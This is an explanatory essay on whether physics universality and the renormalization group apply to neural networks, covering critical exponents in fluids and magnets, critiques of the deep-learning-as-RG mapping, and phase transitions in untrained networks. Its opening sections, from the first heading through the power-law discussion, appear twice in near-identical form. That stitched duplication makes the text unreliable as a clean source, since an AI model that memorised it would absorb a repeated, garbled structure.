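# How Well Statistical-Physics Universality Transfers to Neural Networks

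## What does universality mean in physics, and what do machine-learning researchers mean by it?

Statistical physics derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its many small parts. In this field, universality means that two systems made of very different parts from each other can behave identically at large scales, even sharing exact numerical values. The best-understood cases occur at critical points, which are settings of temperature or another control parameter at which correlations between the parts extend over all lengths. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson explained why different systems share this behaviour by applying a method called the renormalization group (RG) to critical points.

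Machine-learning researchers have used "universality" for several kinds of similarity between trained neural networks, whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable weights. Two networks with different designs, or with different random starting weights, often end up alike in some respect after training. A physicist who knows a system's universality class can compute its exponents from the simplest member of the class. If neural networks fell into classes in the same sense, researchers could settle questions about large, expensive networks by experimenting on small, cheap ones.

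### Fluids and magnets

Below its critical temperature $T_c$, a fluid such as carbon dioxide can exist as liquid and vapour side by side, with the liquid denser. As the temperature rises towards $T_c$, the difference in density shrinks to zero. Close to $T_c$, the difference follows a power law, $\Delta\rho \propto |t|^{\beta}$, where $t = (T-T_c)/T_c$ is the relative distance from the critical temperature and β is a critical exponent. A uniaxial magnet, whose atomic moments point only up or down along one axis, loses its magnetization on heating in the same way and with the same exponent, even though its forces and $T_c$ are different.

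Good measurements took a long time. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977), in *Critical-point universality and fluids*, describe optical experiments within 0.01% of the critical temperature, for which the experimenters built a seven-layered thermostat stable to 20 millionths of a degree. For magnets and liquid mixtures, Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, compiled several dozen later results. (A figure in brackets gives the uncertainty in the last digits, so 0.325(2) means 0.325 ± 0.002.)

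| System | What vanishes at the critical point | β | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon, carbon dioxide, sulphur hexafluoride | Density difference between liquid and vapour | 0.321 to 0.328 | Levelt Sengers and colleagues |
| Isobutyric acid and water | Difference in composition between two liquids | 0.328 | Levelt Sengers and colleagues |
| Uniaxial magnets | Magnetization | 0.325(2), the most precise value | Pelissetto and Vicari |
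| Three-dimensional Ising model | Magnetization | 0.3264 | Calculated |

The 2002 compilation includes a liquid-vapour value of 0.341(2), which differs from the expected value by much more than its error bar. Pelissetto and Vicari describe the overall agreement as substantial, with small discrepancies.

The Ising model in the last row is a lattice of spins, each either +1 or −1, with lower energy when neighbours agree. It is a crude model of a magnet. If +1 instead means that a site holds a molecule and −1 means that it is empty, the same equations give an equally crude model of a gas condensing into a liquid.

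The critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model are now known very precisely. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, obtained ν = 0.62997097(12) and η = 0.036297612(48). The correlation length ξ, the distance over which spins influence one another, diverges as $|t|^{-\nu}$, while η determines how correlations fall off with distance at the critical point. The remaining standard exponents follow from these two; for instance, β = ν(1 + η)/2. Their method, the conformal bootstrap, rules out values that would violate certain consistency conditions. Other methods give nearly the same values. Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues (2026), in *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model*, list ν = 0.62998(5) from simulation and 0.63012(16) from series expansions, though their own perturbative calculation shows a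 slight, systematic tension with the bootstrap. An experiment on a methanol-cyclohexane mixture gave ν = 0.632(2), according to *A Finite Size Scaling Study of Lattice Models* (2010).

Mathematicians have proved much less. *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (2026) shows only that ν lies between about 0.565 and 0.690, and even that result relies on the unproven assumption that the critical Ising model is conformally invariant, a stronger property than looking the same at every magnification. So when physicists say that a fluid and a magnet share *exactly* the same exponent, they are relying on theory, which experiments support to two or three digits.

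### How the renormalization group works

The RG acts on a description of a system, which for the Ising model is the list of couplings between spins. Each step first divides the lattice into cubes of 2 × 2 × 2 spins and replaces each cube with a single block spin that records its average orientation. It then finds the couplings between block spins that reproduce the large-scale statistics of the original system. The new list is usually longer than the old one, because couplings appear between distant spins and among groups of spins. Finally, the step shrinks all lengths by a factor of 2, so that the blocks sit where the original spins sat. The RG then repeats the step on the resulting system, which has the same kind of lattice but different couplings.

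Each renormalization step halves the correlation length, measured in lattice spacings. Away from the critical point, this length is finite, so repeated halving drives the system towards order or disorder. At the critical point, it is infinite and remains so, and the couplings settle at a fixed point, a set of values that further steps don't change. All systems whose descriptions at the critical point flow to the same fixed point form a universality class.

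Near a fixed point, each independent perturbation grows or shrinks by a constant factor $b^{y}$ per step, where *b* is the rescaling factor and *y* depends on the perturbation. A perturbation is relevant if *y* is positive and irrelevant if *y* is negative.

For the 3D Ising model with *b* = 2, the distance from the critical temperature has *y* = 1/ν ≈ 1.59, so it grows by a factor of $2^{1.59}$, or about 3, per step. Reehorst (2021) found a scaling dimension of 3.82951(61) for the leading irrelevant coupling in *Rigorous bounds on irrelevant operators in the 3d Ising model CFT*. Subtracting this from the three dimensions of space gives *y* ≈ −0.83, so each step multiplies the coupling by $2^{-0.83}$ ≈ 0.56. Suppose a magnet starts at a distance of 0.001 from its critical temperature, with an irrelevant coupling of 1. After five steps, each block spin stands for 32,768 original spins. The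 distance from criticality has grown about 245-fold, to 0.245, while the irrelevant coupling has fallen to 0.056.

The exponent ν comes out of this arithmetic directly. Write *u* for the irrelevant coupling and ω for its rate of decay, 0.83. After *n* steps the correlation length in the original units is $2^n$ times that of the coarse-grained system:

$$\xi(t,u) = 2^{n}\,\xi\!\left(2^{n/\nu}t,\; 2^{-n\omega}u\right)$$

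Stop when the first argument reaches 1, which happens when $2^n = t^{-\nu}$. Then

$$\xi(t,u) = t^{-\nu}\,\xi\!\left(1,\; u\,t^{\omega\nu}\right)$$

The power in front depends only on the relevant direction. The irrelevant coupling appears only in the combination $u\,t^{0.52}$, which goes to zero at the critical point, so the factor containing it approaches a constant. Two magnets with different values of $u$ therefore have the same ν.

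At any finite distance from the critical point, *u* still matters. The factor $t^{0.52}$ is about 0.21 when the temperature is 5% from critical and 0.008 when it is 0.01% away. This explains a long-standing puzzle that Levelt Sengers and colleagues recount. Since 1900, experimenters had reported β near 0.35 for fluids, which did not match the Ising model. Within 5% of the critical temperature, data from five fluids, including helium, water and xenon, even fell onto a single curve (a scaling collapse) when rescaled with β set to 0.35. β came down to the Ising value only in measurements much closer to $T_c$. Anyone who fits a power law over a limited range, in a fluid or in a neural network, can likewise get a good fit with the wrong exponent.

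### What the members of a class share

Members of a universality class have the same critical exponents and the same scaling functions, the shapes of the curves onto which their data collapse. Their critical temperatures differ. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon. Their amplitudes, the constants that multiply the power laws, also differ, although certain ratios of amplitudes are the same across a class.

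Three properties determine a system's universality class: the dimension of space, the symmetry of the order parameter (the quantity that vanishes at the critical point), and whether the forces have short or long range. The shape of the lattice does not affect the class. In one experiment, impurities did not affect the exponents either: a deliberately contaminated sample of sulphur hexafluoride gave the same values as the pure fluid. Real fluids lack the Ising model's symmetry between up and down, but Pelissetto and Vicari cite calculations in which the effects of this asymmetry die away faster than those of the leading irrelevant coupling.

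Changing one of the three properties changes the exponents, but often only slightly. Levelt Sengers and colleagues tabulated theoretical values of β of 0.325 for spins with one component, 0.346 for two and 0.365 for three. A measurement with 10% uncertainty could not distinguish the first two. A magnet's apparent class can also change as it approaches the critical point. If its spins have three components and slightly prefer one axis, it shows three-component exponents at first and Ising exponents closer to the critical point. Rough agreement between two exponents is therefore weak evidence for a shared class.

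### Power laws without a critical point

The technical sense of "universality" dates from the early 1970s. Rodriguez notes that physicists later extended it, by analogy, to problems such as percolation and protein folding, where they could identify scale invariance and apply the same RG mathematics. Others extended it much more freely. The physicist Petter Holme objects to this in *Universality* (2021), an essay on self-organized criticality, the idea that many natural systems drive themselves to a critical point without anyone tuning them. Per Bak, the idea's best-known advocate, treated power-law distributions as proof of criticality. Holme answers that a power law doesn't prove criticality, because although some quantities follow power laws at a critical point, dozens of unrelated mechanisms also produce them.

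A power law can arise without a critical point or universality. For example, suppose a population grows exponentially at rate *g* and stops growing at a random moment, with a constant chance *s* per unit time. The probability that its final size exceeds *x* times its starting size is $x^{-s/g}$. This is an exact power law, but the model has no critical point, and the exponent isn't universal because it depends on *s* and *g*.

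Holme also complains that advocates of self-organized criticality used "details don't matter" both to justify simple models and to excuse them when they failed to match reality. I think this is the more serious of his two complaints for anyone borrowing the idea.

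## What does universality mean in physics, and what do machine-learning researchers mean by it?

Statistical physics derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its many small parts. In this field, universality means that systems with very different parts can behave identically at large scales, even sharing exact numerical values. The best-understood cases occur at critical points, which are settings of temperature or another control parameter at which correlations between the parts extend over all lengths. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson explained why these systems behave alike by applying a method called the renormalization group (RG) to critical points.

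Machine-learning researchers also apply the word "universality" to neural networks, the trained systems behind modern AI, whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable weights. They use it for several similarities that often appear between trained networks with different designs or different random starting weights. In physics, someone who knows a system's universality class can compute its exponents from the simplest member of the class. If neural networks fell into classes in the same sense, researchers could settle questions about large, expensive networks by experimenting on small, cheap ones.

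### Fluids and magnets

Below its critical temperature $T_c$, a fluid such as carbon dioxide can exist as a liquid and a less dense vapour side by side. As the temperature rises towards $T_c$, the difference in density $\Delta\rho$ shrinks to zero. Close to $T_c$ it follows a power law, $\Delta\rho \propto |t|^{\beta}$, where $t = (T-T_c)/T_c$ is the relative distance from the critical temperature and $\beta$ is a critical exponent. A uniaxial magnet, whose atomic moments point only up or down along one axis, loses its magnetization on heating with the same exponent, even though its forces and $T_c$ are different.

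Good measurements took a long time. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977), in *Critical-point universality and fluids*, describe optical experiments on pure fluids within 0.01% of the critical temperature, for which the experimenters built a seven-layered thermostat stable to 20 millionths of a degree. They also report a precise result for a mixture of two liquids. For magnets, Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, compiled later measurements. (A figure in brackets gives the uncertainty in the last digits, so 0.325(2) means 0.325 ± 0.002.)

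| System | What vanishes at the critical point | β |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon, carbon dioxide, sulphur hexafluoride | Density difference between liquid and vapour | 0.321 to 0.328 |
| Isobutyric acid and water | Difference in composition between the two liquids | 0.328 |
| Uniaxial magnets | Magnetization | 0.325(2), the most precise value |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | Magnetization | 0.3264, by calculation |

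Not every measurement agrees. The 2002 compilation includes a liquid-vapour value of 0.341(2), which is off by much more than its error bar. Pelissetto and Vicari describe the overall agreement as substantial, with small discrepancies.

The Ising model in the last row is a lattice of spins, each +1 or −1, with lower energy when neighbours agree. It is a crude model of a magnet and an equally crude model of a fluid. If +1 stands for a site that holds a molecule and −1 for an empty one, the same equations describe a gas condensing.

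Physicists now know the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model very precisely. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) obtained ν = 0.62997097(12) and η = 0.036297612(48) using the conformal bootstrap, a method that rules out values that violate certain consistency conditions. The correlation length ξ, the distance over which spins influence one another, diverges as $|t|^{-\nu}$, while η governs how correlations fall off with distance at the critical point. The other standard exponents follow from these two; for instance, β = ν(1 + η)/2. Other methods give nearly the same values. *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues, 2026) lists ν = 0.62998(5) from simulation and 0.63012(16) from series expansions, though the paper's own perturbative calculation shows a slight, systematic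 tension with the bootstrap. In the laboratory, a methanol-cyclohexane mixture gave ν = 0.632(2), according to *A Finite Size Scaling Study of Lattice Models* (2010).

Mathematicians have proved much less. *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (2026) narrows ν only to between about 0.565 and 0.690, and this result depends on the unproven assumption that the critical Ising model is conformally invariant, a stronger property than looking the same at every magnification. Physicists therefore say that a fluid and a magnet share *exactly* the same exponent because theory predicts it, and experiments support that prediction to two or three digits.

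### How the renormalization group works

The RG acts on a description of a system, which for the Ising model is the list of couplings between spins. In each step, we first divide the lattice into cubes of 2 × 2 × 2 spins and replace each cube with a single block spin that represents the average orientation of the spins in it. We then work out which couplings between block spins reproduce the large-scale statistics of the original system. The new list is usually longer than the old one, because couplings appear between distant spins and among groups of spins. Finally, we shrink all lengths by a factor of 2, so that the block spins have the same spacing as the original spins. This gives a system on the same kind of lattice with different couplings, and we repeat the step on it.

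Each step halves the correlation length, measured in lattice spacings. Away from the critical point, this length is finite, so repeated halving drives the system towards plain order or disorder. At the critical point, it is infinite and stays infinite, and the couplings settle at a fixed point, a set of values that further steps don't change. All systems whose critical descriptions flow to the same fixed point form a universality class.

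Near a fixed point, each independent perturbation grows or shrinks by a constant factor $b^{y}$ per step, where *b* is the rescaling factor and *y* depends on the perturbation. A perturbation is relevant if it grows (*y* > 0) and irrelevant if it shrinks (*y* < 0).

For the 3D Ising model with *b* = 2, the distance from the critical temperature has *y* = 1/ν ≈ 1.59, so it grows about threefold per step. Reehorst (2021), *Rigorous bounds on irrelevant operators in the 3d Ising model CFT*, found a scaling dimension of 3.82951(61) for the leading irrelevant coupling. Subtracting this from the three dimensions of space gives *y* ≈ −0.83, so each step multiplies the coupling by $2^{-0.83}$ ≈ 0.56. Suppose a magnet starts at a distance of 0.001 from its critical temperature, with an irrelevant coupling of 1. After five steps, each block spin stands for 32,768 original spins, the distance has grown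 about 245-fold to 0.245, and the irrelevant coupling has fallen to 0.056.

The exponent ν comes out of this arithmetic directly. Write *u* for the irrelevant coupling and ω for its rate of decay, 0.83. After *n* steps the correlation length in the original units is $2^n$ times that of the coarse-grained system:

$$\xi(t,u) = 2^{n}\,\xi\!\left(2^{n/\nu}t,\; 2^{-n\omega}u\right)$$

Stop when the first argument reaches 1, which happens when $2^n = t^{-\nu}$. Then

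$$\xi(t,u) = t^{-\nu}\,\xi\!\left(1,\; u\,t^{\omega\nu}\right)$$

The power in front depends only on the relevant direction. The irrelevant coupling *u* appears only as $u\,t^{0.52}$, which goes to zero at the critical point, so the factor containing it approaches a constant. Two magnets with different values of *u* therefore have the same ν.

At any finite distance from the critical point, though, *u* still matters. The factor $t^{0.52}$ is about 0.21 when the temperature is 5% from critical and 0.008 when it is 0.01% away. This explains a puzzle that Levelt Sengers and colleagues recount. Since 1900, experimenters had reported β near 0.35 for fluids, which did not match the Ising model. Data from five fluids, including helium, water and xenon, even showed a scaling collapse within 5% of the critical temperature when β was set to 0.35, although that exponent was wrong. Only the measurements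 much closer to $T_c$ brought β down to the Ising value. Anyone who fits a power law over a limited range, in a fluid or in a neural network, also risks getting a good fit with the wrong exponent.

### What the members of a class share

Members of a universality class share their critical exponents and their scaling functions, which are the shapes of the curves onto which their data collapse. Their critical temperatures differ. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon. Their amplitudes, the constants that multiply the power laws, also differ, although certain ratios of amplitudes are the same across a class.

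Three properties determine the universality class: the dimension of space, the symmetry of the order parameter (the quantity that vanishes at the critical point), and whether the forces have short or long range. The shape of the lattice does not affect the class. In one experiment, a deliberately contaminated sample of sulphur hexafluoride had the same exponents as the pure fluid. Real fluids lack the Ising model's symmetry between up and down, but Pelissetto and Vicari cite calculations in which the effects of this asymmetry decay faster than those of the leading irrelevant coupling.

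Changing one of the three properties does change the exponents, though often not by much. In the theoretical values that Levelt Sengers and colleagues tabulated, β is 0.325 for spins with one component, 0.346 for two and 0.365 for three. A measurement with 10% uncertainty could not distinguish one component from two. A magnet's apparent class can also change as it approaches the critical point. If its spins have three components but align slightly more easily along one axis, it shows three-component exponents at first and Ising exponents closer in. Rough agreement between two systems' exponents is therefore weak evidence that they share a class.

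### Power laws without a critical point

The technical sense of "universality" dates from the early 1970s. Rodriguez notes that physicists later extended it, by analogy, to problems such as percolation and protein folding, where they could identify scale invariance and apply the same RG mathematics. Others extended it much more freely. In *Universality* (2021), the physicist Petter Holme objects to its use in work on self-organized criticality, the idea that many natural systems evolve toward a critical point without anyone tuning them. Per Bak, the idea's best-known advocate, took power-law distributions as proof of criticality. Holme answers that any implication runs from criticality to power laws. Some quantities do follow power laws at a critical point, but dozens of unrelated mechanisms also produce them.

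In one such mechanism, a population grows exponentially at rate *g* and stops growing at a random moment, with a constant chance *s* per unit time. The probability that it ends up more than *x* times its starting size is $x^{-s/g}$. This is an exact power law, but it involves no critical point, and its exponent isn't universal because it depends on *s* and *g*.

Holme also complains that believers in self-organized criticality used "details don't matter" to justify very simple models, and then again to excuse models whose output did not fit reality. If the claim is used that way, no observation can count against it, which matters for anyone who borrows the idea. Details sometimes matter. When a team in Oslo measured avalanches in real piles, one particular kind of rice produced the predicted power law, but sand did not.

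### What machine-learning researchers mean

In interpretability research, which studies what trained networks compute, "universality" usually concerns features and circuits. In their 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that different models form analogous features, such as units that respond to curves, and analogous circuits connecting them. They presented this as a speculative claim and drew comparisons with early cell biology, not with critical points. The claim involves no exponent. A related claim is representational convergence, the finding that separately trained networks encode the same inputs in similar ways. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends this claim to networks trained on different kinds of data. The evidence for convergence consists of similarity scores, which come in degrees and depend on the measure chosen.

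Neural scaling laws, the fitted power laws that relate a network's loss to its size, data or compute, do have exponents that can be compared. Here the vocabulary overlaps most with that of physics, and Holme's warning applies most directly. A straight line on a logarithmic plot of loss does not show that there is a critical point.

A fourth usage comes from probability theory, where the large-scale outcome of many random ingredients often does not depend on their exact distribution. The simplest case is the central limit theorem, which can be understood in RG terms. If we repeatedly add independent random numbers in pairs and divide each sum by √2, the variance stays the same and the bell curve is the fixed point. Each round reduces skewness to 0.71 of its value and excess kurtosis to half, so both are irrelevant in the RG sense, while a nonzero mean grows by a factor of 1.41 and is relevant.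 Similar theorems cover large random matrices and very wide networks with random weights. This is the machine-learning sense closest to the physics, but these theorems rely on independence, and training makes weights depend on one another.

A few researchers do use universality in the sense it has in the study of critical phenomena. In *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, Seidler and Abel (2025) added increasing noise to images until image classifiers failed. They treated accuracy as an order parameter and found that the width of the transition follows a power law in model size. They were looking for universality classes, but concede that limited computing power kept them from testing a large enough variety of models. This is a serious gap, because universality is a claim about different systems. They also claim to have shown that the principles of statistical mechanics hold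 for deep learning, but one such transition is not enough to establish that.

The analogy has also come up explicitly in online debate about singular learning theory, which studies learning through the geometry of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights). A supporter of the theory suggested that many architecture choices might matter as little to what a network learns as microscopic details do near a critical point. Symmetries would determine the universality class, as they help to do in physics, and most details of the map from weights to functions would be irrelevant. A critic replied that this depends on what "most" means. Fully connected and convolutional networks generalize in noticeably different ways, as do LSTMs (an older design for processing sequences) and transformers, and the critic attributed those differences to the map from weights to functions.

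The objection narrows the claim of universality without refuting it. Magnets with one-component and three-component spins also differ, and physicists put them in different classes. But if each major architecture gets its own class, researchers have to say in advance which design changes move a network into a different class. Physicists can do this because they can calculate whether a perturbation grows or shrinks under coarse-graining. Neither side of the exchange proposed a coarse-graining step that would allow the same calculation for a network.

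There are four tests for any claim that neural networks show universality in the physicists' sense. The first three concern explanation, and the fourth concerns observation: whether the networks share exponents. Shared exponents would be interesting on their own, but unless the claim also passes the first three tests, there is little reason to expect another network, or a much larger one, to have the same exponents.

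1. **A defined scale and coarse-graining step.** Researchers must specify what counts as fine detail in a network, and give a rule for averaging it out and rescaling.
2. **A fixed point.** Repeating the step must lead to a description that the step leaves unchanged.
3. **A sorting of perturbations.** Changes to architecture, data or training must grow or shrink under the step, so that the theory itself picks out the details that do not matter.
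4. **Exponents that agree.** Systems that differ in detail must have the same exponents, within errors small enough to tell one class from the next.

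## Has universality in the physicists' sense been shown in any neural network?

Physicists have shown something close to universality in untrained networks and in a simplified theory of trained ones, but not in the trained networks that people use. An older and better-known claim, that a deep network carries out the renormalization group (RG) as data pass through its layers, does worst on the four tests.

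### Layers as renormalization steps

The claim goes back to Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), which studies restricted Boltzmann machines. These machines learn the statistics of a dataset without labels. Each has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Each unit is +1 or −1, like an Ising spin. An energy function $E(v,h)$ couples the visible units $v$ to the hidden units $h$, and training adjusts it until the machine produces visible patterns about as often as they occur in the data. Stacking these machines makes a deep network, in which the hidden units of one machine supply the data for the next.

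The physicist Leo Kadanoff had devised an approximate form of the RG with similar ingredients. It couples the original spins $v$ to a smaller set of coarse-grained spins $h$ through an adjustable function $T(v,h)$, then sums over the original spins:

$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_{v} e^{\,T(v,h)-H(v)}$$

Here $H$ is the energy function of the original spins and $H'$ that of the coarse-grained ones. The physicist adjusts $T$ to bring the two free energies as close as possible. Mehta and Schwab set $T(v,h) = H(v) - E(v,h)$. The exponent on the right then becomes $-E(v,h)$, and the sum gives the probabilities of the hidden units in a Boltzmann machine. On this reading, the hidden layer is the coarse-grained system.

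A network that does this for a one-dimensional chain of Ising spins has been written down explicitly. Each layer removes every other spin, which changes the coupling $J$ between neighbours to $J'$, where $\tanh J' = \tanh^2 J$. A coupling of 1 becomes 0.66 after one layer, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, approaching a fixed point at zero, where the spins are independent. The network's weights came from the known solution, not from training.

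*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) argues that the RG has little to do with learning from unlabelled data. A physicist who coarse-grains has already decided to predict large-scale behaviour. To predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, for example, the physicist can keep the temperature and discard the positions of the molecules. On this view, the RG is more like supervised learning, in which the labels determine which features matter. *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (Schwab and Mehta, 2016) replies that the critics misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure and that a supposed counterexample to the mapping fails.

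Some of this dispute is about what should be called "renormalization", as Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick acknowledge. They ask instead whether the idea of a fixed point can give concrete insight into learning algorithms. They sort perturbations in a toy model of images, where replacing each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average multiplies one parameter by 4, leaves another unchanged and divides a third by 4. But this calculation classifies statistical properties of images, not changes to a network.

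De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, found a more serious gap. The equations that Mehta and Schwab matched constrain the probabilities of the visible units and those of the hidden units separately, but not how the two sets of units vary together. Hidden units that are statistically independent of the visible ones can satisfy these equations, in which case the hidden layer holds no information about the data. So the equations show that a Boltzmann machine is consistent with the RG, but not that it performs the RG.

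The same researchers then compared trained machines with renormalization steps. They used 30,000 configurations of a 32 × 32 Ising lattice near its critical temperature (2.269 in their units). Each layer of their stack had a quarter as many units as the one before, to match averaging over 2 × 2 blocks. Many hidden units correlated with a compact patch of neighbouring spins, as a block spin does. This supports the analogy, because the machine's design doesn't specify which spins are neighbours.

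The temperature behaved differently. With block averaging, the measured temperature of a lattice that started above the critical point roughly doubled with each step, from about 2.3 to 4.8 to 11. In a stack of three trained machines, lattices that started above the critical point cooled between the second layer and the third. Lattices that started at the critical temperature, or below it at 2.0, jumped to a high temperature and stayed there, although the RG would drive those that started at 2.0 towards order.

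In another experiment, de Mello Koch and colleagues fed a single machine's output back into it many times. The resulting configurations had the right exponent for correlations between spins, but not for correlations between local energies, which probe shorter distances. Repeated passes also moved configurations towards the critical temperature, whereas the RG moves them away from it.

Even a perfect match would not have settled whether neural networks show universality, because the exponents in these experiments belong to the Ising model that supplied the data. Any network that learned the data well enough would reproduce them. The mapping does provide a coarse-graining step and, for the one-dimensional chain, a fixed point. But it provides no way to calculate which changes to a network shrink under repeated coarse-graining, and it predicts no exponent that different networks should share.

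### Signals in untrained networks

Even an untrained network, whose weights are random, changes the signals passing through its layers. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) followed pairs of inputs through untrained networks and measured the correlation between the two signals at each layer. Their order parameter ρ is one minus this correlation, so it is zero when the signals coincide.

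Depth corresponds to time. If two signals become identical, they remain identical in every later layer, because each layer applies the same operation to both. Physicists call this an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but not leave. An epidemic that has died out is another example.

The spread of the random weights determines what happens. If it is small, ρ shrinks to zero, and a deep network gives almost the same output for every input. This is the ordered phase. If the spread is large, small differences between inputs grow, and ρ settles at a positive value. This is the chaotic phase. Close to the boundary between them, in very wide fully connected networks, ρ follows

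$$\frac{d\rho}{d\ell} = A\,\delta\,\rho - B\,\rho^2$$

where ℓ is the depth, δ is the distance of the weight spread from its critical value, and *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the details of the network. Both critical exponents can be read off this equation. In the chaotic phase, ρ stops changing when it equals $A\delta/B$, so it is proportional to the first power of δ, and β = 1. Small departures from the final value decay over a depth of about $1/(A|\delta|)$, so this correlation depth also diverges with an exponent of 1. On the boundary itself, ρ falls as $1/(B\ell)$.

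These are the mean-field exponents, which physicists expect when every part of a system interacts with every other. *A* and *B* do not affect them. When Tamai and colleagues rescaled the axes with these constants, curves for several activation functions fell onto one, except in the early layers. (The activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input.)

The theory also predicts that some changes do matter. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin had already sorted activation functions into universality classes, one of which contains tanh, sine and the error function. ReLU, a popular alternative, leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With ReLU, the last term of the equation contains $\rho^{3/2}$ instead of $\rho^2$, and ρ falls as $1/\ell^2$ on the boundary. Some designers let a small fraction of each negative input through. Letting 1% through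 changes the constant by about 2% but doesn't change the exponent.

In convolutional networks, each unit takes its input only from a neighbourhood in the previous layer. If such a network has a limited number of channels (parallel sets of units that scan the same input), ρ fluctuates randomly. In the established theory of absorbing states, this noise is a relevant perturbation that moves the system into the directed-percolation class, which also includes simple models of epidemics.

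| Untrained network | Class | β | Correlation-depth exponent | ρ on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh and similar | Mean-field | 1 | 1 | $\ell^{-1}$ |
| Fully connected, ReLU and similar | Separate class | – | – | $\ell^{-2}$ |
| Convolutional, one-dimensional | Directed percolation | 0.276 | 1.734 | $\ell^{-0.16}$ |
| Convolutional, two-dimensional | Directed percolation | 0.58 | 1.29 | $\ell^{-0.45}$ |

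The evidence is much better for the fully connected networks, whose exponents follow from a calculation. For the convolutional networks, Tamai and colleagues took the exponents from the physics literature and chose the critical weight spread that made the curves collapse. The collapse is reasonable, though the one-dimensional curves are visibly tilted, which the team attributes to ρ almost never reaching exactly zero. Still, a collapse with assumed exponents is weaker evidence than measured exponents, as the fluid data that collapsed with β = 0.35 show.

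This is the strongest case so far in which theory can explain why different networks share exponents. It is weaker on the first two tests, because moving from layer to layer is evolution in time rather than an averaging out of fine detail, and identical signals are a fixed point of that evolution, not of the RG. For the fully connected networks, the exponents come from expanding an equation around its critical point. For the convolutional ones, the RG argument is taken from existing work on the physics of absorbing states.

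The larger limitation is that the exponents describe networks before training. Tamai and colleagues did work out some consequences for training in the limit of very wide layers, where the initial state largely determines how training goes. In that limit, the network trains slowly if *B* multiplied by the number of layers is too small, and its output on new inputs hardly depends on the input if the product is too large. They conclude that tuning a deep network to the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for the best generalization. Since *B* varies along the boundary, universality does not determine what depth a designer should choose.

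### A renormalization group for trained networks

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) comes closest to doing for trained networks what Wilson did for magnets. It starts from a very wide network, whose outputs behave as a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel measures how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together.

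The kernel's eigenmodes define scale. Each eigenmode is a pattern of output across the whole range of inputs, and its eigenvalue measures how much the outputs of random networks vary along that pattern. The modes are ranked by eigenvalue, and for many real datasets the eigenvalue of the *k*th mode falls roughly as $k^{-(1+a)}$. (The paper writes α for *a*, but α is also the standard name of a critical exponent.) Modes with high *k* correspond to fine detail.

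Training on *P* examples, with noise of strength κ in the training process, recovers a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa/P}$$

of the target's component along mode *k*, where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue. The fraction is one half when $\lambda_k = \kappa/P$. If $\lambda_k$ equals $k^{-(1+a)}$, this happens at

$$k_P = \left(\frac{P}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1+a)}$$

Suppose *P*/κ is 10,000. If *a* = 1, the threshold is at mode 100, and the network learns 99% of mode 10 but only 1% of mode 1,000. If *a* = 0.2, the eigenvalues fall more slowly, so the threshold rises to about mode 2,150.

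An RG step removes the highest modes, which the network can't learn, by averaging over their possible values. It then stretches the numbering of the remaining modes to fill the original range and rescales the outputs to match. In a Gaussian theory, the modes are independent, so removing some doesn't affect the others. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore add a weak interaction between modes and calculate how its strength changes with each step. This interaction can represent finite width or a change to the loss function.

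For magnets, this calculation gives each perturbation a single exponent *y* that sets how fast it grows, but here it gives a range. The modes are discrete, and the interaction links them in matching pairs, so rescaling does not affect all its contributions equally. Those that involve average outputs grow as $b^{y}$, where *b* is the rescaling factor, while those that involve random fluctuations within a mode can grow as slowly as $b^{y-1}$. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the range from *y* − 1 to *y* a scaling interval. In a special case they treat in detail, *y* = 2(1 + *a*), so for *a* = 0.2 the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4. Each halving of the number of modes then multiplies the interaction by between 2.6 and 5.3, before smaller corrections. The interaction is relevant throughout this interval, and would be irrelevant if the whole interval lay below zero.

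The network theory also lacks the Wilson-Fisher fixed point, which determines the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model of magnets. At that fixed point, an interaction's growth under rescaling exactly balances its weakening from averaging out fluctuations. In the network theory, the size of the averaging terms depends on how much coarse-graining has already taken place, so the balance point moves at each step and the couplings cannot settle there. The remaining fixed point is the Gaussian process without interactions.

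Universality here comes from less coarse-graining, unlike in magnets. Coarse-graining makes two magnets in the same class more alike, because their differences are irrelevant, but it makes two networks with different interactions less alike, because the interaction grows. The coarse-graining stops at the threshold $k_P$, which rises with more data. With 10,000 modes and *a* = 1, the RG halves the number of modes 6.6 times before it reaches the threshold if *P*/κ is 10,000, and only 3.3 times if *P*/κ is a million. The interaction therefore grows less in networks trained on more data, so they become more like Gaussian processes and more like each other.

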